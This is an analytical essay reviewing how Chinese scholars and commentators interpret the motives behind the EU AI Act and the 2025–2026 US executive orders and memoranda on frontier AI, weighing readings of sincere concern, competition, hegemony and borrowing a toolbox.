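Chinese academics have written about the EU AI Act at far greater length than diplomats or newspapers have, and some ask directly what the EU wants from it. Many start from the Brussels effect. In *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗?*, a 23-page paper, Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024) consider whether the Act will produce one. Both are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's law school, and they published in *Deutschland-Studien* (德国研究), a journal on Germany and Europe. They worked largely from drafts, so some of their detail is out of date. Their definition of AI comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and many of the duties they describe come from Council texts of 2022. Their argument about how European rules spread does not depend on those details.

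### The five-condition test

Su and Shen take their conditions from the law professor Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect". One jurisdiction can set standards for the world on its own only if five conditions hold. Its market must be large enough that foreign companies would rather comply than leave. It must have the legal powers and experience to punish violators. It must prefer strict rules. Those rules must target something that can't move, such as European consumers, rather than something like a registered office, which a company can relocate to avoid a tax. Finally, the product must be hard enough to split by market that a company prefers one worldwide version to a special European one.

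In their view, the AI Act meets four of these conditions. Europe has too many consumers for companies to give up. The EU showed its regulatory capacity in competition law, where it fined Google nearly $10 billion in total between 2017 and 2019, and a single regulation keeps member states from fragmenting the market that gives the EU its power. The EU also prefers strict rules, as in its 2003 directive on hazardous substances in electronics, which China, Japan, South Korea and California took up in their own laws. Finally, the Act covers the whole AI supply chain, down to the consumer, so companies can't easily avoid it by moving.

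Su and Shen's main doubt is about indivisibility, which can be technical, legal or economic. Google faced the technical kind when it had to adjust its worldwide business because it could not store data collected in the EU separately. Merger control is an example of the legal kind, since the strictest authority can stop a deal everywhere. For AI the most likely kind is economic, because training a second model just for Europe would cost so much. But software is easy to copy and alter, and digital companies can separate their European business through subsidiaries, choice-of-law clauses and regional privacy policies. Su and Shen think the Brussels effect may stall if developers learn to make a cheap special edition for the EU (欧盟特供).

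A developer that wants to stay in Europe adopts one worldwide standard only if *s* > *w*, where *s* is the cost of building and maintaining a separate European version and *w* is the cost, through slower releases or lost features, of following EU rules elsewhere too. Suppose, for illustration, that *w* is $50 million. If a separate version requires retraining the model for $500 million, the developer follows EU rules everywhere. If it requires only a filter and a location check for $5 million, the developer releases a separate European version. The choice can therefore differ between duties in the same Act. A copyright policy governs the training data and so affects the model everyone uses, whereas a developer can comply with the ban on inferring employees' emotions by switching off one feature in Europe.

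Legal advice to Chinese exporters supports both possibilities. Wang Zhipeng and Qu Guangyi (2026), in *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, tell companies to disable prohibited functions in the EU version of a product or reliably isolate them by geography. This is the special edition Su and Shen had in mind. But Wang and Qu also expect companies to reuse in other markets the risk management, data governance and documentation they build for Europe. If they are right, companies may adopt EU-style compliance systems elsewhere while following the prohibitions only in Europe.

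Su and Shen also ask whether other governments can accept the Act's content. They compare it with Order 14110 and the Bletchley Declaration and find five shared themes: safety, human rights, transparency, international cooperation and innovation. The Act covers all of them except cooperation, so its principles should not put other governments off, but its cost might. As a warning, they cite research finding that in the six months after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, small European companies had trouble raising money while large ones gained an advantage in compliance.

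Their caution looks justified so far, at least for legislation. In an undated analysis, the think tank CEPA found that Peru had followed the EU's blueprint and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Bradford distinguishes this copying by governments, the *de jure* effect, from a *de facto* effect in which companies apply European rules worldwide without any new law. Indivisibility matters mainly for the *de facto* effect, which can't be measured by counting foreign laws.

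### Fear of risk and the wish to lead

Su and Shen write that the EU is trying to repeat in AI its earlier success as a leader in regulation, and that the Act's breadth and foreign reach show this ambition (野心). They connect the ambition with the EU's weakness in industry. In 2022, private investment in AI came to $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, and they place the EU behind both countries in industry and research spending. Becoming the rule-setter for AI would give the EU more weight in international negotiations. This is a hegemony reading because it treats the spread of the rules as something Brussels intends, not only as the result of a market mechanism.

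Yet these scholars treat Europe's fears as genuine. They attribute the EU's strictness to risk aversion among its policymakers, which European citizens share and want their governments to act on. This is compatible with the explanation based on industrial weakness, which accounts for the EU's wish to see others follow its rules. Sources outside China also describe this ambition. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the American think tank Brookings, reports that some EU policymakers consider a worldwide standard a critical goal.

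Su and Shen's account is hard to read as an accusation that exporting rules is illegitimate, because they turn Bradford's description of European power into advice for Chinese legislators. They write that China should use its lead in AI development to pursue "a Chinese version of the Brussels effect" (中国版“布鲁塞尔效应”). A basic law would set out general principles, avoid harsh limits on research and provide for sandboxes, in which developers test new systems under supervision. Special laws, backed by the size of China's market, would impose strict rules on widely used applications, with targets that can't move and standards that companies can't split between markets.

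*人工智能立法* (Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, 2024), published in the same journal later that year, doubts that China has the means. It argues that China, compared with the EU, does not yet have an internal market large enough to support strict regulation, and that it is still catching up with the United States in AI. Su and Shen base their argument on the size of China's market and on its claimed lead in AI, although their own investment figures put the United States well ahead. Neither article gives figures for the size of the market, so readers can't tell from them which pair is right.

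Even a very large market might not be enough to produce a Chinese Brussels effect, because American frontier developers have kept their leading chatbots out of mainland China, and Chinese rules therefore bind few of the companies they would have to reach. China could still spread its rules by exporting models or by persuading other governments to copy its rules, but Bradford's mechanism starts with foreign companies that want to enter the market. Ma (2024), a researcher at Peking University, describes something closer to persuasion in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*. Ma thinks China wants to become an "alternative regulatory power" to the EU, with an approach that lets emerging economies limit AI's risks without giving up their chance to develop it.

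### A moat for European companies

Xu and Zhang criticise the EU more harshly than Su and Shen do, though they too begin with the Act's declared aims. They accept that the law seeks to protect individual rights and keep people in charge of AI, and they think that in practice it favours rights over industry. They say the root cause of the EU's safety-first approach is its lagging technology sector. They argue that the EU, unable to win as a competitor, chose to make the rules instead, and that it wants to use strict law to restrain foreign technology giants and dig a "moat" (护城河) for its own companies. They see the Act's high standards and penalties as an attempt to shut out companies from elsewhere, and as showing a clear protectionist tendency.

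A weakness of this argument is that European developers have to meet the same standards, often with fewer lawyers than Google. Xu and Zhang warn that compliance costs may push investment out of Europe and hold back European innovation. Such harm to the companies the law supposedly protects is evidence against a protectionist intent, though Brussels may have had that intent and designed the law badly. Xu and Zhang offer no drafting history or statements by officials to outweigh this evidence. Their source for the "defensive" purpose of the Brussels effect is *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), by Almada and Radu, two scholars at the European University Institute in Florence.

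They argue that Europe is strict because it imports its AI, so China, which has its own AI industry, should not copy the EU's order of priorities. They recommend a law that mainly encourages industry but sets a fixed minimum of safety, with risk levels that change as a technology matures. Self-driving systems, for example, might start as high-risk and drop to low-risk once the technology and the roads are ready. They also worry that a strict reading of the EU's ban on subliminal manipulation would cover ordinary app recommendations, and want a Chinese law to leave those of Douyin and Taobao alone.

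They object to the Act's "long-arm jurisdiction" (长臂管辖), a term Chinese writers commonly use for American sanctions on foreign companies, arguing that it causes legal conflicts and weakens multilateral cooperation. But they also propose that a Chinese AI law should cover any activity abroad that affects, or may affect, China's national interest, the public interest or individuals' lawful rights. They would add blocking rules against other countries' long-arm claims. On paper, this reach is wider than the EU's, which requires some link to Europe, such as the use of a system's output there.

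Ma's version of the moat argument is easier to defend because it concerns the Act's effects, which could favour European companies even if nobody in Brussels drafted it for that purpose. The dominant AI companies in Europe are American, and strict regulation favours Europe's small ones because they are much less likely to break the rules. The dominant companies in China are Chinese, and the central regulators try not to burden them with compliance costs.

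Tan Yinliang, Zhang Yi and Wang Qi (2024) give the two motives more equal weight in *全球AI监管新纪元*, an article from the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai. Their section on the EU is headed "trading the market for regulation" (以市场换监管), which echoes China's old policy of trading market access for foreign technology. They trace the Act to the regard for civil rights and privacy that Europe developed after the Second World War, to legislative habit, and to a search for consensus that makes drafters consider wider public interests. They add that few European internet companies grew as large as American or Chinese ones, so the EU cares more about restraining the leading foreign companies and can use the Act as leverage to protect its own.

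*通用人工智能监管决策研究* (Wang Zijian, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, takes the closest look at how European companies influenced the rules for frontier models. It traces those rules from June 2022 to December 2023 through drafts, company position papers and records of lobbying meetings. For the first year, the EU's legislators kept the duties strict despite intense lobbying by Google, Microsoft and other multinationals. Then two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, lobbied through their own governments. France, Germany and Italy changed their positions, and the December compromise dropped many of the strict provisions. Wang Zijian attributes the small companies' success to better access, more credible information and values closer to the EU's idea of technological sovereignty.

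Wang Zijian somewhat exaggerates the retreat by describing the result as little more than self-regulation for most models. The final Act still requires every provider to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and it exempts only certain open-source models from technical documentation. The finding still fits poorly with the moat theory, because European governments helped their developers by weakening the rules, which also benefited American developers. It fits a broader competition reading, in which governments loosen safety rules to help their industries.

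### How scholars explain the delays

The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Shanghai International Studies University's guide for exporting companies, which describes the EU as a would-be rule-maker, presents the delay as a pragmatic turn under pressure from global competition and from an industry angry about compliance costs. It says Europe is moving from "rigid containment" (刚性围堵) towards helping companies use AI. It cites an October 2025 strategy that put about €1 billion into fields such as health care, manufacturing and energy, and concludes that the EU has given up on matching American spending on general foundation models.

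The same guide also attributes the Act's original strictness to competition. It describes the Act as a "legal restraint" (法律牵制) on American technology giants and a search for "offset advantage" (错位优势), in which Europe uses its rules and large market to make up for weak technology. A theory that treats both the strict rule and its postponement as signs of competition is hard to disprove. The university could plausibly reply that Europe's calculation changed once the costs became clear, but the theory would then need separate evidence of what EU legislators expected in 2024, which the guide does not supply.

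Wang and Qu, both of East China University of Political Science and Law, published their compliance report on the same Shanghai platform seventeen days later. They say the EU moved the dates because technical standards, compliance tools and the member states' preparations were late, and they give no political reasons. They warn companies that the delay applies to high-risk systems, not to the whole Act.

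Only one paragraph of their 28-page report concerns the EU's attitude to China. In it, they note that the Act does not classify or punish companies by nationality, and they see insufficient evidence of harsher enforcement against Chinese companies. They add that selective enforcement is possible, because the EU has called China a "systemic rival" since 2019 and has since made "de-risking" part of its China policy. They do not address the purpose of the law itself.

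Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), which Yao Xu and He Wenxiang wrote in April while the amendment was still under negotiation, is more useful for understanding motive because it compares what changed with what did not. Yao and He attribute the Commission's proposal to industry lobbying, American pressure and anxiety about competitiveness, and show where the European Parliament and the Council resisted it. Both wanted to keep a strict necessity test for processing sensitive data. The Council restored the duty to register systems whose providers claim an exemption from the high-risk rules, and both bodies added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Yao and He conclude that lawmakers agreed to later deadlines and a somewhat wider scope, but not to lower standards.

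Lawmakers who cared only about industry had every reason to give up the data and registration rules as well, so their refusal is some evidence of sincere concern about rights. It provides little evidence about their concern over frontier risks, because the amendment left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

By 2026 some Chinese authors also doubted conditions that Su and Shen had considered secure. *欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026), an article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, lists four strains on the Act: technical complexity, the cost of coordinating the EU with its member states, uneven timing, and overlap with other EU laws. Its abstract also says that Europe's AI market has limited appeal. If so, the EU is weaker on market size and regulatory capacity than Su and Shen believed, and other countries are unlikely to adopt the Act as a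 whole. This forecast does not depend on any view of the EU's motives. The article treats the Act as a toolbox, recommending that China borrow selected tools such as risk levels, phased implementation and sandboxes.

### Coding one article passage by passage

In *欧盟《人工智能法案》对北京市科技产业的影响及应对* (2025), a four-page article, the economists Jia Ruizhe and Li Yang advise the city of Beijing on how the Act will affect its technology companies. They use every one of the readings, which shows why a single label often doesn't fit an article.

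| Part of the article | What Jia and Li write | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The Act sets a benchmark (标杆) for other countries | None, though approving |
| Background | New technology needs a "bottom line" (底线), or technology giants will act recklessly | Sincere concern |
| Background | The EU urgently needs to seize leadership and discourse power | Hegemony |
| Main features | Risk levels, duties for general-purpose models, sandboxes, a loophole for small models | Toolbox |
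| Effects on the city | The Act is of a piece with recent Western trade measures against China | Competition |
| Advice | The city can borrow computing thresholds and improve on the EU's lists of regulated uses | Toolbox |
| Advice | The city should guard against "new small yards" and "new high walls" | Competition |

The last phrase adapts "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's slogan for tight controls on a narrow set of technologies such as advanced chips. By applying it to the AI Act, Jia and Li liken a product-safety law to an export ban. They also discuss the Act alongside restrictions on chip sales to China.

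The "small yards" fit better under competition than hegemony, as the paper's stated concern is losing markets and technology, not being excluded from rule-making. A coder could still reasonably choose hegemony, which includes keeping others out of rule-making. The passage on discourse power is also hard to classify, because the same section describes the EU as wanting to maintain its advantage in strategic industries.

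Two of their hostile passages contain questionable factual claims. They present the Act as a key step in carrying out Europe's economic security strategy, but the EU announced that strategy in June 2023, more than two years after the Commission proposed the Act. They also write that AI can no longer recognise faces in public places in the EU, but the ban covers real-time identification for law enforcement, with exceptions, as Wang and Qu correctly explain.

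A coder can test which reading supports the conclusion by deleting passages and checking which advice still follows. Jia and Li give advice on local regulation, industry associations, data security and cross-border strategy. Without the hostile passages, the advice on the first three would stand almost unchanged. The advice to look first to Southeast Asia, Japan and South Korea does rely on those passages, although high compliance costs in Europe could also justify it. The article's main practical advice therefore fits the "toolbox" reading, but Jia and Li consider the competition warning important enough to include in the abstract.

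### How much of this is about motive

Most of the works above judge motive somewhere, but they are a poor sample because this section focuses on authors who discuss European ambitions. The footnotes of Xu and Zhang give a rough idea of the wider literature. They cite seven Chinese articles whose titles refer to the Act, and four of those titles mention "lessons" or a "mirror" for China (启示, 镜鉴), the usual mark of a toolbox reading. Seven articles is a small sample, and a title can't show what an article contains. Wuhan University's *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026) is typical of the genre. It compares an American model built on flexibility, a European one built on rights and a Chinese one that balances development with safety, and accepts the stated aims of each.

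International relations scholars were asking about the EU's motives before the Act became law. Cai Cuihong and Zhang Ruoyang (2022), in *“技术主权”和“数字主权”话语下的欧盟数字化转型战略*, describe the protection of human rights as a "handle" (抓手) for a digital strategy with aims both inside and outside Europe. They also expect the EU to act more opportunistically between China and the United States. Legal scholars seldom start from such a view of the EU, and they usually discuss its motives only in the course of another argument.

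Chinese law journals expect an article on foreign law to end with advice for China, and the articles by Su and Shen and by Xu and Zhang both close with long sections of proposals. An author who wants China to regulate lightly can support that proposal by arguing that Europe regulates strictly because its own industry is weak, and that its approach therefore has no bearing on a stronger industry. Xu and Zhang argue this. Their account of Europe's motive may still be correct, but their proposal gives them a reason to prefer it.

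Reliance on Western authors is a more serious limit. Su and Shen take the five conditions from Bradford, the idea of European risk aversion from the American political scientist David Vogel, and evidence of Europe's industrial lag from an American think tank. Xu and Zhang cite Su and Shen on the Act's foreign reach. European critics also write directly for Chinese readers. The German labour lawyer Däubler first published *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* (2024), which warns of burdens on small companies, in a Chinese law journal. A Peking University institute circulated a digest of *欧盟《人工智能法案》* (2024), in which Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, questions whether the Act will govern AI or stifle it.

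When Chinese scholars write that the EU wants to set the world's rules, they are often repeating a Western argument. Their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence about the EU, though it does show which Western arguments they find convincing. Wang Zijian is the exception. He went back to the drafts and lobbying records and found that legislators resisted the large American companies for a year, then gave way to European ones.

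## Policy and international relations scholarship on US executive orders

Chinese scholars of international relations ask directly what Washington wants from its AI orders, a question that writers in the law journals seldom ask about Brussels. Some of the most detailed work comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai Cuihong, who co-wrote the 2022 article on Europe's digital sovereignty, is a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies and deputy director of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Researchers at the latter center analysed two of Trump's June 2026 directives within three weeks of their signing. Because these writers are colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence of wider Chinese opinion than agreement among unconnected scholars would be.

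### Biden's order in hindsight

Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) finished writing *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power") in May, sixteen months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. They write that the Biden administration gave preventing risk the same importance as developing technology, and they attribute this partly to the Democrats' habit of governing by values and partly to rivalry. In their account, Biden's team saw AI as a central arena of "democracy against authoritarianism" (民主对抗威权). If AI escaped control, fell into the wrong hands or discriminated against citizens, the harm would weaken the legitimacy of American democracy and so hurt the United States in its contest with other systems.

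Under this explanation, the fear of harm is genuine but also serves a competitive purpose. A government with this motive would test its own models whatever China did, because harm from them would damage its legitimacy at home, but it would have much less reason to help China make Chinese models safe. The promise in Order 14110 to promote safety principles with competitors is therefore evidence against Cai and Wang's explanation, though only weak evidence, because such a promise is very easy to make.

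Cai and Wang's evidence for the ranking is thin. Their footnotes cite the order itself, a 2023 research plan and two national security documents of October 2024. These show that Biden's officials wrote a great deal about safety, but Cai and Wang cite nothing for the link to authoritarianism. In the next paragraph they write that all three administrations before Trump's second term treated support for innovation as the government's first task (首要任务). If so, Biden didn't give risk equal weight. They may mean only that Biden came closer to a balance than Obama or Trump had, which would be easier to defend.

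Earlier Chinese readings of the order were less favorable. Observers in Global Times called it narrow-minded, though they granted that it touched on consumer protection and civil rights, while Su and Shen mainly noted what it had in common with the EU Act. Cai and Wang are probably more generous partly because they wrote after the order was revoked. Their argument relies on a contrast between Biden and Trump, and the revocation made Biden look more serious about the order.

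Their passage on Biden also leaves out a large part of his record. It mentions the $52.7 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act provided for American semiconductors, but not the export controls that kept advanced chips from China. Three months later, Cai focused on those controls in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai says that Trump's first administration restricted particular Chinese firms, while Biden's identified and restricted what any frontier model depends on, such as chip manufacturing, design software and high-bandwidth memory. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns how Biden governed American companies and the other how he treated China. But the article alone gives a milder picture of Biden than Cai holds.

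### From a technology logic to a power logic

Cai and Wang's main claim is that American AI strategy changed in kind when Trump returned to office. Under the "technology logic" (技术逻辑), a government treats AI as a tool for national development. It both funds research and sets limits, though administrations balance the two differently. Under the "power logic" (权力逻辑), a government treats AI capability as a form of national power, alongside economic output and military spending, and control over it becomes a policy goal in itself.

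Cai and Wang also argue that Trump uses AI policy to display his own authority. They cite his cancellation of Biden's measures, appointments that reward loyalty over expertise, and his campaign for "unbiased" AI, which they regard as itself a conservative ideology.

Most of Cai and Wang's evidence is a survey of the administration's projects and policies, including the $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres, a rise in the tax credit for chip makers from 25% to 35%, an April 2026 memorandum that uses the Defense Production Act to support energy supply, and a programme of AI teaching in schools. These show ambition, but a government that followed the technology logic would do the same things if it wanted its industry to grow. Cai and Wang also describe Trump's first term, which they class under the technology logic, as an effort to consolidate American "global technological hegemony" (全球科技霸权).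 The national aims of the two periods therefore seem to differ more in degree than in kind.

Their discussion of exports adds more, because it explains how deregulation could serve American hegemony. In July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote the export of complete packages of American chips, models and applications, and in March 2026 the Commerce Department invited industry consortia to propose such packages. The scholars argue that a country that builds its data centres on this equipment will find it hard to replace. The country also adopts American technical standards and loses its say over data governance and supply chains, until it becomes, in their phrase, a carrier for spreading America's unilateral rules. On this account, Washington can shape other countries' rules without passing any safety law for them to copy.

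Cai and Wang add that the test for joining has changed. Biden sought allies who shared American values, whereas Trump accepts any country, including the United Arab Emirates, that will use American technology and respect American export controls. They call the result "technological bloc formation" (技术阵营化). Their argument is weakest where it infers dependence from the programme's design, because they give no example of a buyer that has changed its rules because of an American package.

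These scholars cite Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, as evidence that the power logic also applies within the United States. They read it alongside the legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, in which the White House says that states should not regulate AI development or punish developers for what users do. In their reading, the two documents move decisions from the states to Washington so that AI policy serves a single national strategy. States were legislating actively at the time, with 1,561 AI bills introduced in 45 states in the first three months of 2026, by the scholars' count.

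Competition is a simpler explanation for the same order. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai says that Republicans want to spare companies conflicting state rules because they fear that early, heavy regulation will slow American innovation. That motive would be enough to explain Order 14365, even without any wish for power over the states. If this explanation is right, the government would put little in place of the state rules, whereas a government that wanted to control AI would replace them with demanding federal ones.

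The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is much better evidence for Cai and Wang's thesis. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its technology in related projects. A government that cared only about the race with China would hardly punish one of its own leading laboratories, and one that cared mainly about safety wouldn't punish a company for a safety restriction. Cai and Wang conclude that Trump puts the security of his power above the security of the technology, which explains the Pentagon's decision better than the other readings do.

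### The June 2026 order as a test

Cai and Wang finished writing before Trump signed Order 14409, the frontier-model order of 2 June 2026, but they had seen a *New York Times* report of 4 May that the White House was considering government vetting of new models. They took the report as support for their argument that Trump removes restrictions when a company's technology adds to his power and imposes them when it threatens him. They argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with its unusual hacking ability, had become a threat.

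Later events fit the thesis poorly. Trump called off a signing planned for late May shortly before it was due to begin. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan 2026) quotes his explanation that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of "Voluntary"*, citing Axios, says that the investor David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, worked with a White House economic official to obtain the shorter window, voluntary participation and the ban on mandatory licensing. It is not obvious why a president who wanted power over AI companies would forbid his own government to license their products.

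Cai and Wang could reply that the lead over China is itself national power. But their thesis covers both US power over other countries and the president's power over American companies, and in June 2026 the two conflicted.

| Measure, June 2026 | Serves national power over rivals? | Serves government power over companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Review window cut from a reported 90 days to 30 | Yes, by speeding releases | No |
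| No mandatory licence | Yes, by the same route | No |
| NSA director decides which models the order covers | Possibly | Yes, though participation is voluntary |
| Suppliers may not disable models in military use | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Mixed: it denies them to rivals but costs foreign sales | Yes |

Every row has a "yes" or a "possibly", so the theory can count both a strict order and a lax one as power, and neither is strong evidence for it. To make the theory testable, Cai and Wang would have to say which kind of power takes priority when they conflict. The order suggests that the lead over China took priority, at least on how fast companies may release models. The last two rows suggest the opposite once the military or foreign access is involved.

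In an analysis published five days after the signing, Yao Xu and three colleagues at Fudan call the order a "limited but important security adjustment" inside a policy that still favours deregulation. In their view, the White House wants to see the most powerful models early and coordinate their release, but will not accept the political and industrial drawbacks of a licensing system. They think any American security review now has to work within the constraint of competition with China.

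The team calls the adjustment important, despite stressing how much of it the White House had cut, because they compare the order with Trump's 2025 policy, which left safety to the companies. Compared with that policy, the classified tests of hacking ability are new, as is a Treasury-led clearing house to find software flaws and distribute the repairs. The history of the draft supports the team's view more than they point out. Trump could easily have dropped the idea in May, when prominent technology figures reportedly opposed it, but he signed a weaker version about two weeks later, so some of the concern about safety had survived the objection about China.

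The same authors note that the account of Mythos Preview's abilities, which prompted the order, came mainly from Anthropic and its partners. This includes the report that participants in Anthropic's security programme had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. But they don't suggest that Washington invented the threat. They conclude that all countries face a dilemma, because they want the benefits of powerful models but must also deal with the security risks when those abilities spread. They therefore attribute the order's testing provisions to sincere concern, and the limits on those provisions to competition.

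A comparison with China's own rules would have been harsher. Sheehan explains that Chinese developers must register a public generative model and, before release, test it with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, with at least 90% of the answers "correct". Much of this is censorship rather than protection against cyberattack, but he judges the burden far heavier than anything in either version of Trump's order. Yao and colleagues could have written that the US government now requests less from its companies than the Chinese government requires from its own. They mention the contrast only once, and attribute it to WilmerHale, an American law firm.

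### Memorandum 11 and access to models

Three days after the June order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces a Biden memorandum of October 2024. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), written by the same four researchers and two colleagues and published on 24 June, places the memorandum at the end of a sequence. In their account, Trump first removed Biden's constraints, then steered computing power and public research towards national goals, and in 2026 began to intervene directly in how companies supply their models and what limits they may set.

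Some of the memorandum's terms support that last step. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a model in national security use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also bring in models from several suppliers, so that no single company can impose its conditions on them. Following an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, the team connects the first of these rules to the dispute with Anthropic. It believes companies have less and less room to keep their own limits in such contracts.

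The team also severely criticizes the memorandum's limits on the government. They call its red lines "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment", because the text does not specify whether Congress, the courts or the executive has the authority to draw them. By the standard reasoning in their field, a promise is credible when breaking it would harm whoever made it, or when somebody else can enforce it. Neither condition holds if the executive both draws the red lines and decides whether it has crossed them. The ease with which Trump replaced Biden's memorandum strengthens this argument. A classified annex on sensitive issues may contain firmer rules, but a foreign government couldn't rely on rules it can't read.

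The analysis uses "red lines" for both Anthropic's restrictions on weapons and surveillance and the government's own limits, but it never lists the government's limits. It would be stronger if it did, because readers can follow the objection about authority but can't tell which promises it affects.

The team then connects safety testing with access to technology. Under the June order, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early, after the government's own 30-day window. Memorandum 11 adds a channel for the national security agencies, whose procurement rules must let them adopt new models quickly. Everyone else gets the model later or gets a weaker one. A test that began as a check on hacking ability thus becomes the first step in a tiered system of access, in which a company's security record and relations with the government matter as well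 as its money.

The Fudan team sees this system extending abroad. The memorandum orders the intelligence agencies to assess foreign AI that may threaten American security or competitiveness, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. The team expects such assessments to label some countries' technology as risky and to rally partners against it. Frontier AI would then spread in a "more pronounced bloc-based pattern", which might exclude countries of the Global South and developers of open-source models. Because the team foresees a contest over who may cooperate and who may help make the rules, this is the clearest interpretation of US policy as hegemony in the Fudan texts.

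The domestic half of the argument follows closely from the two documents. The foreign half assumes that the order's trusted partners are the start of a policy towards countries, but the order provides for early access without saying that allied states come first. Staged release could also be meant for defence. If a model can find flaws in the software of banks and power stations, a government that feared cyberattacks would want the people who run that software to have the model before attackers do. A partner list made up of hospitals and utilities would suggest defence, while one that followed diplomatic alignment would suggest a bloc. The White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders can't yet check.

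The team's own account of 12 June does not fit well with the idea of a bloc. That day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls would apply to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 everywhere outside the United States, and to all foreign persons inside it. Officials reportedly feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Anthropic then disabled access to both models worldwide. The controls did not reward allies, since they excluded Britain and Japan along with China. The episode may still have influenced the team's analysis, because the 7 June paper was mostly about bargaining in Washington, while the 24 June paper is much more concerned with exclusion.

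### Comment on a federal frontier law

By September 2026 Congress was discussing something stricter than a voluntary framework. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state laws. Cai told Guancha.cn in August that Republicans fear premature regulation will make the United States lose to China, while Democrats fear that a lack of regulation will produce social disorder and a public backlash, which will eventually harm innovation too. Cai accepts the Democrats' worries about jobs, discrimination and privacy as sincere, but thinks both parties agree on the need to beat China and disagree about how. On this reading, a federal frontier law would be a compromise about how to compete, motivated partly by real concern about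 harm.

Chinese commentators in the press were blunter in criticizing a proposal from a company, Anthropic. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and on Washington to tighten controls on chips for China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve references to China in the essay and quoted the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang, who called the argument hostile and groundless. He also called it contradictory, since Amodei admits that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

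Two days later, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, extended the charge to Amodei's opponents. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had rejected a moratorium because it would give up the American edge over China. The experts Qi cites hold that both sides want to contain China and protect American hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, argues that companies finding it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down but will not do so themselves. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade regards talk of runaway AI as a story that protects investors whose money has not bought a decisive lead.

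Ma's prediction concerns voluntary restraint, so a binding law would partly answer it. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every American laboratory, none could continue while the others stopped. The chip controls make Ma's wider suspicion harder to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a waiting period delays American models by three months and tighter controls delay Chinese models by a year. The American lead would then grow by nine months. Without the controls it would shrink by three, and Washington would have made a real sacrifice. Chinese readers don't have to infer the intended effect, because Amodei wrote that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly". However, the package doesn't prove bad faith, since someone who feared both an accident and a Chinese lead would propose the same combination.

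Qi's experts do not discuss the Senate draft or any particular duty it would create. The official comment Qi quotes is also general. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition hamper global governance and serve nobody.

In a post on X on 7 December, Amodei restated which measures Anthropic would support in state and federal law. A report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), lists the main elements: internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to delay or stop dangerous releases. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. The site also reports Amodei's admission that an earlier, leaked legislative text from Anthropic was too broad in overriding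 state law, and appends a Chinese translation of his post. The site uses one headline to ask whether he is training Claude while stepping on the brake, but the report attributes no motive to him, does not mention containment, and does not repeat the accusation that surrounded the September essay.

Gao Wen, the computer scientist who once lectured the Politburo on AI, rejected the slowdown for a different reason. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount" and that he wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the *South China Morning Post*). Gao sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, so his view probably matters more to policy than Ma's theory of what American companies want. Because his objection doesn't depend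 on American motives, better evidence that Americans who call for a pause are sincere might not change China's answer.

### American sources in Chinese analysis

The scholars base these judgements largely on American material. Of the 59 notes in Cai and Wang's article, nine cite Chinese works, including four in the opening survey of earlier research and one for the description of Trump as an "imperial" president. Nearly all the others cite US government documents and the English-language press. These are sensible sources for facts, since the White House publishes its orders and American reporters hear about the disputes behind them. But the Fudan team's reading of the June order depends heavily on the account of the 90-day draft, which is only as reliable as the leaks to those reporters.

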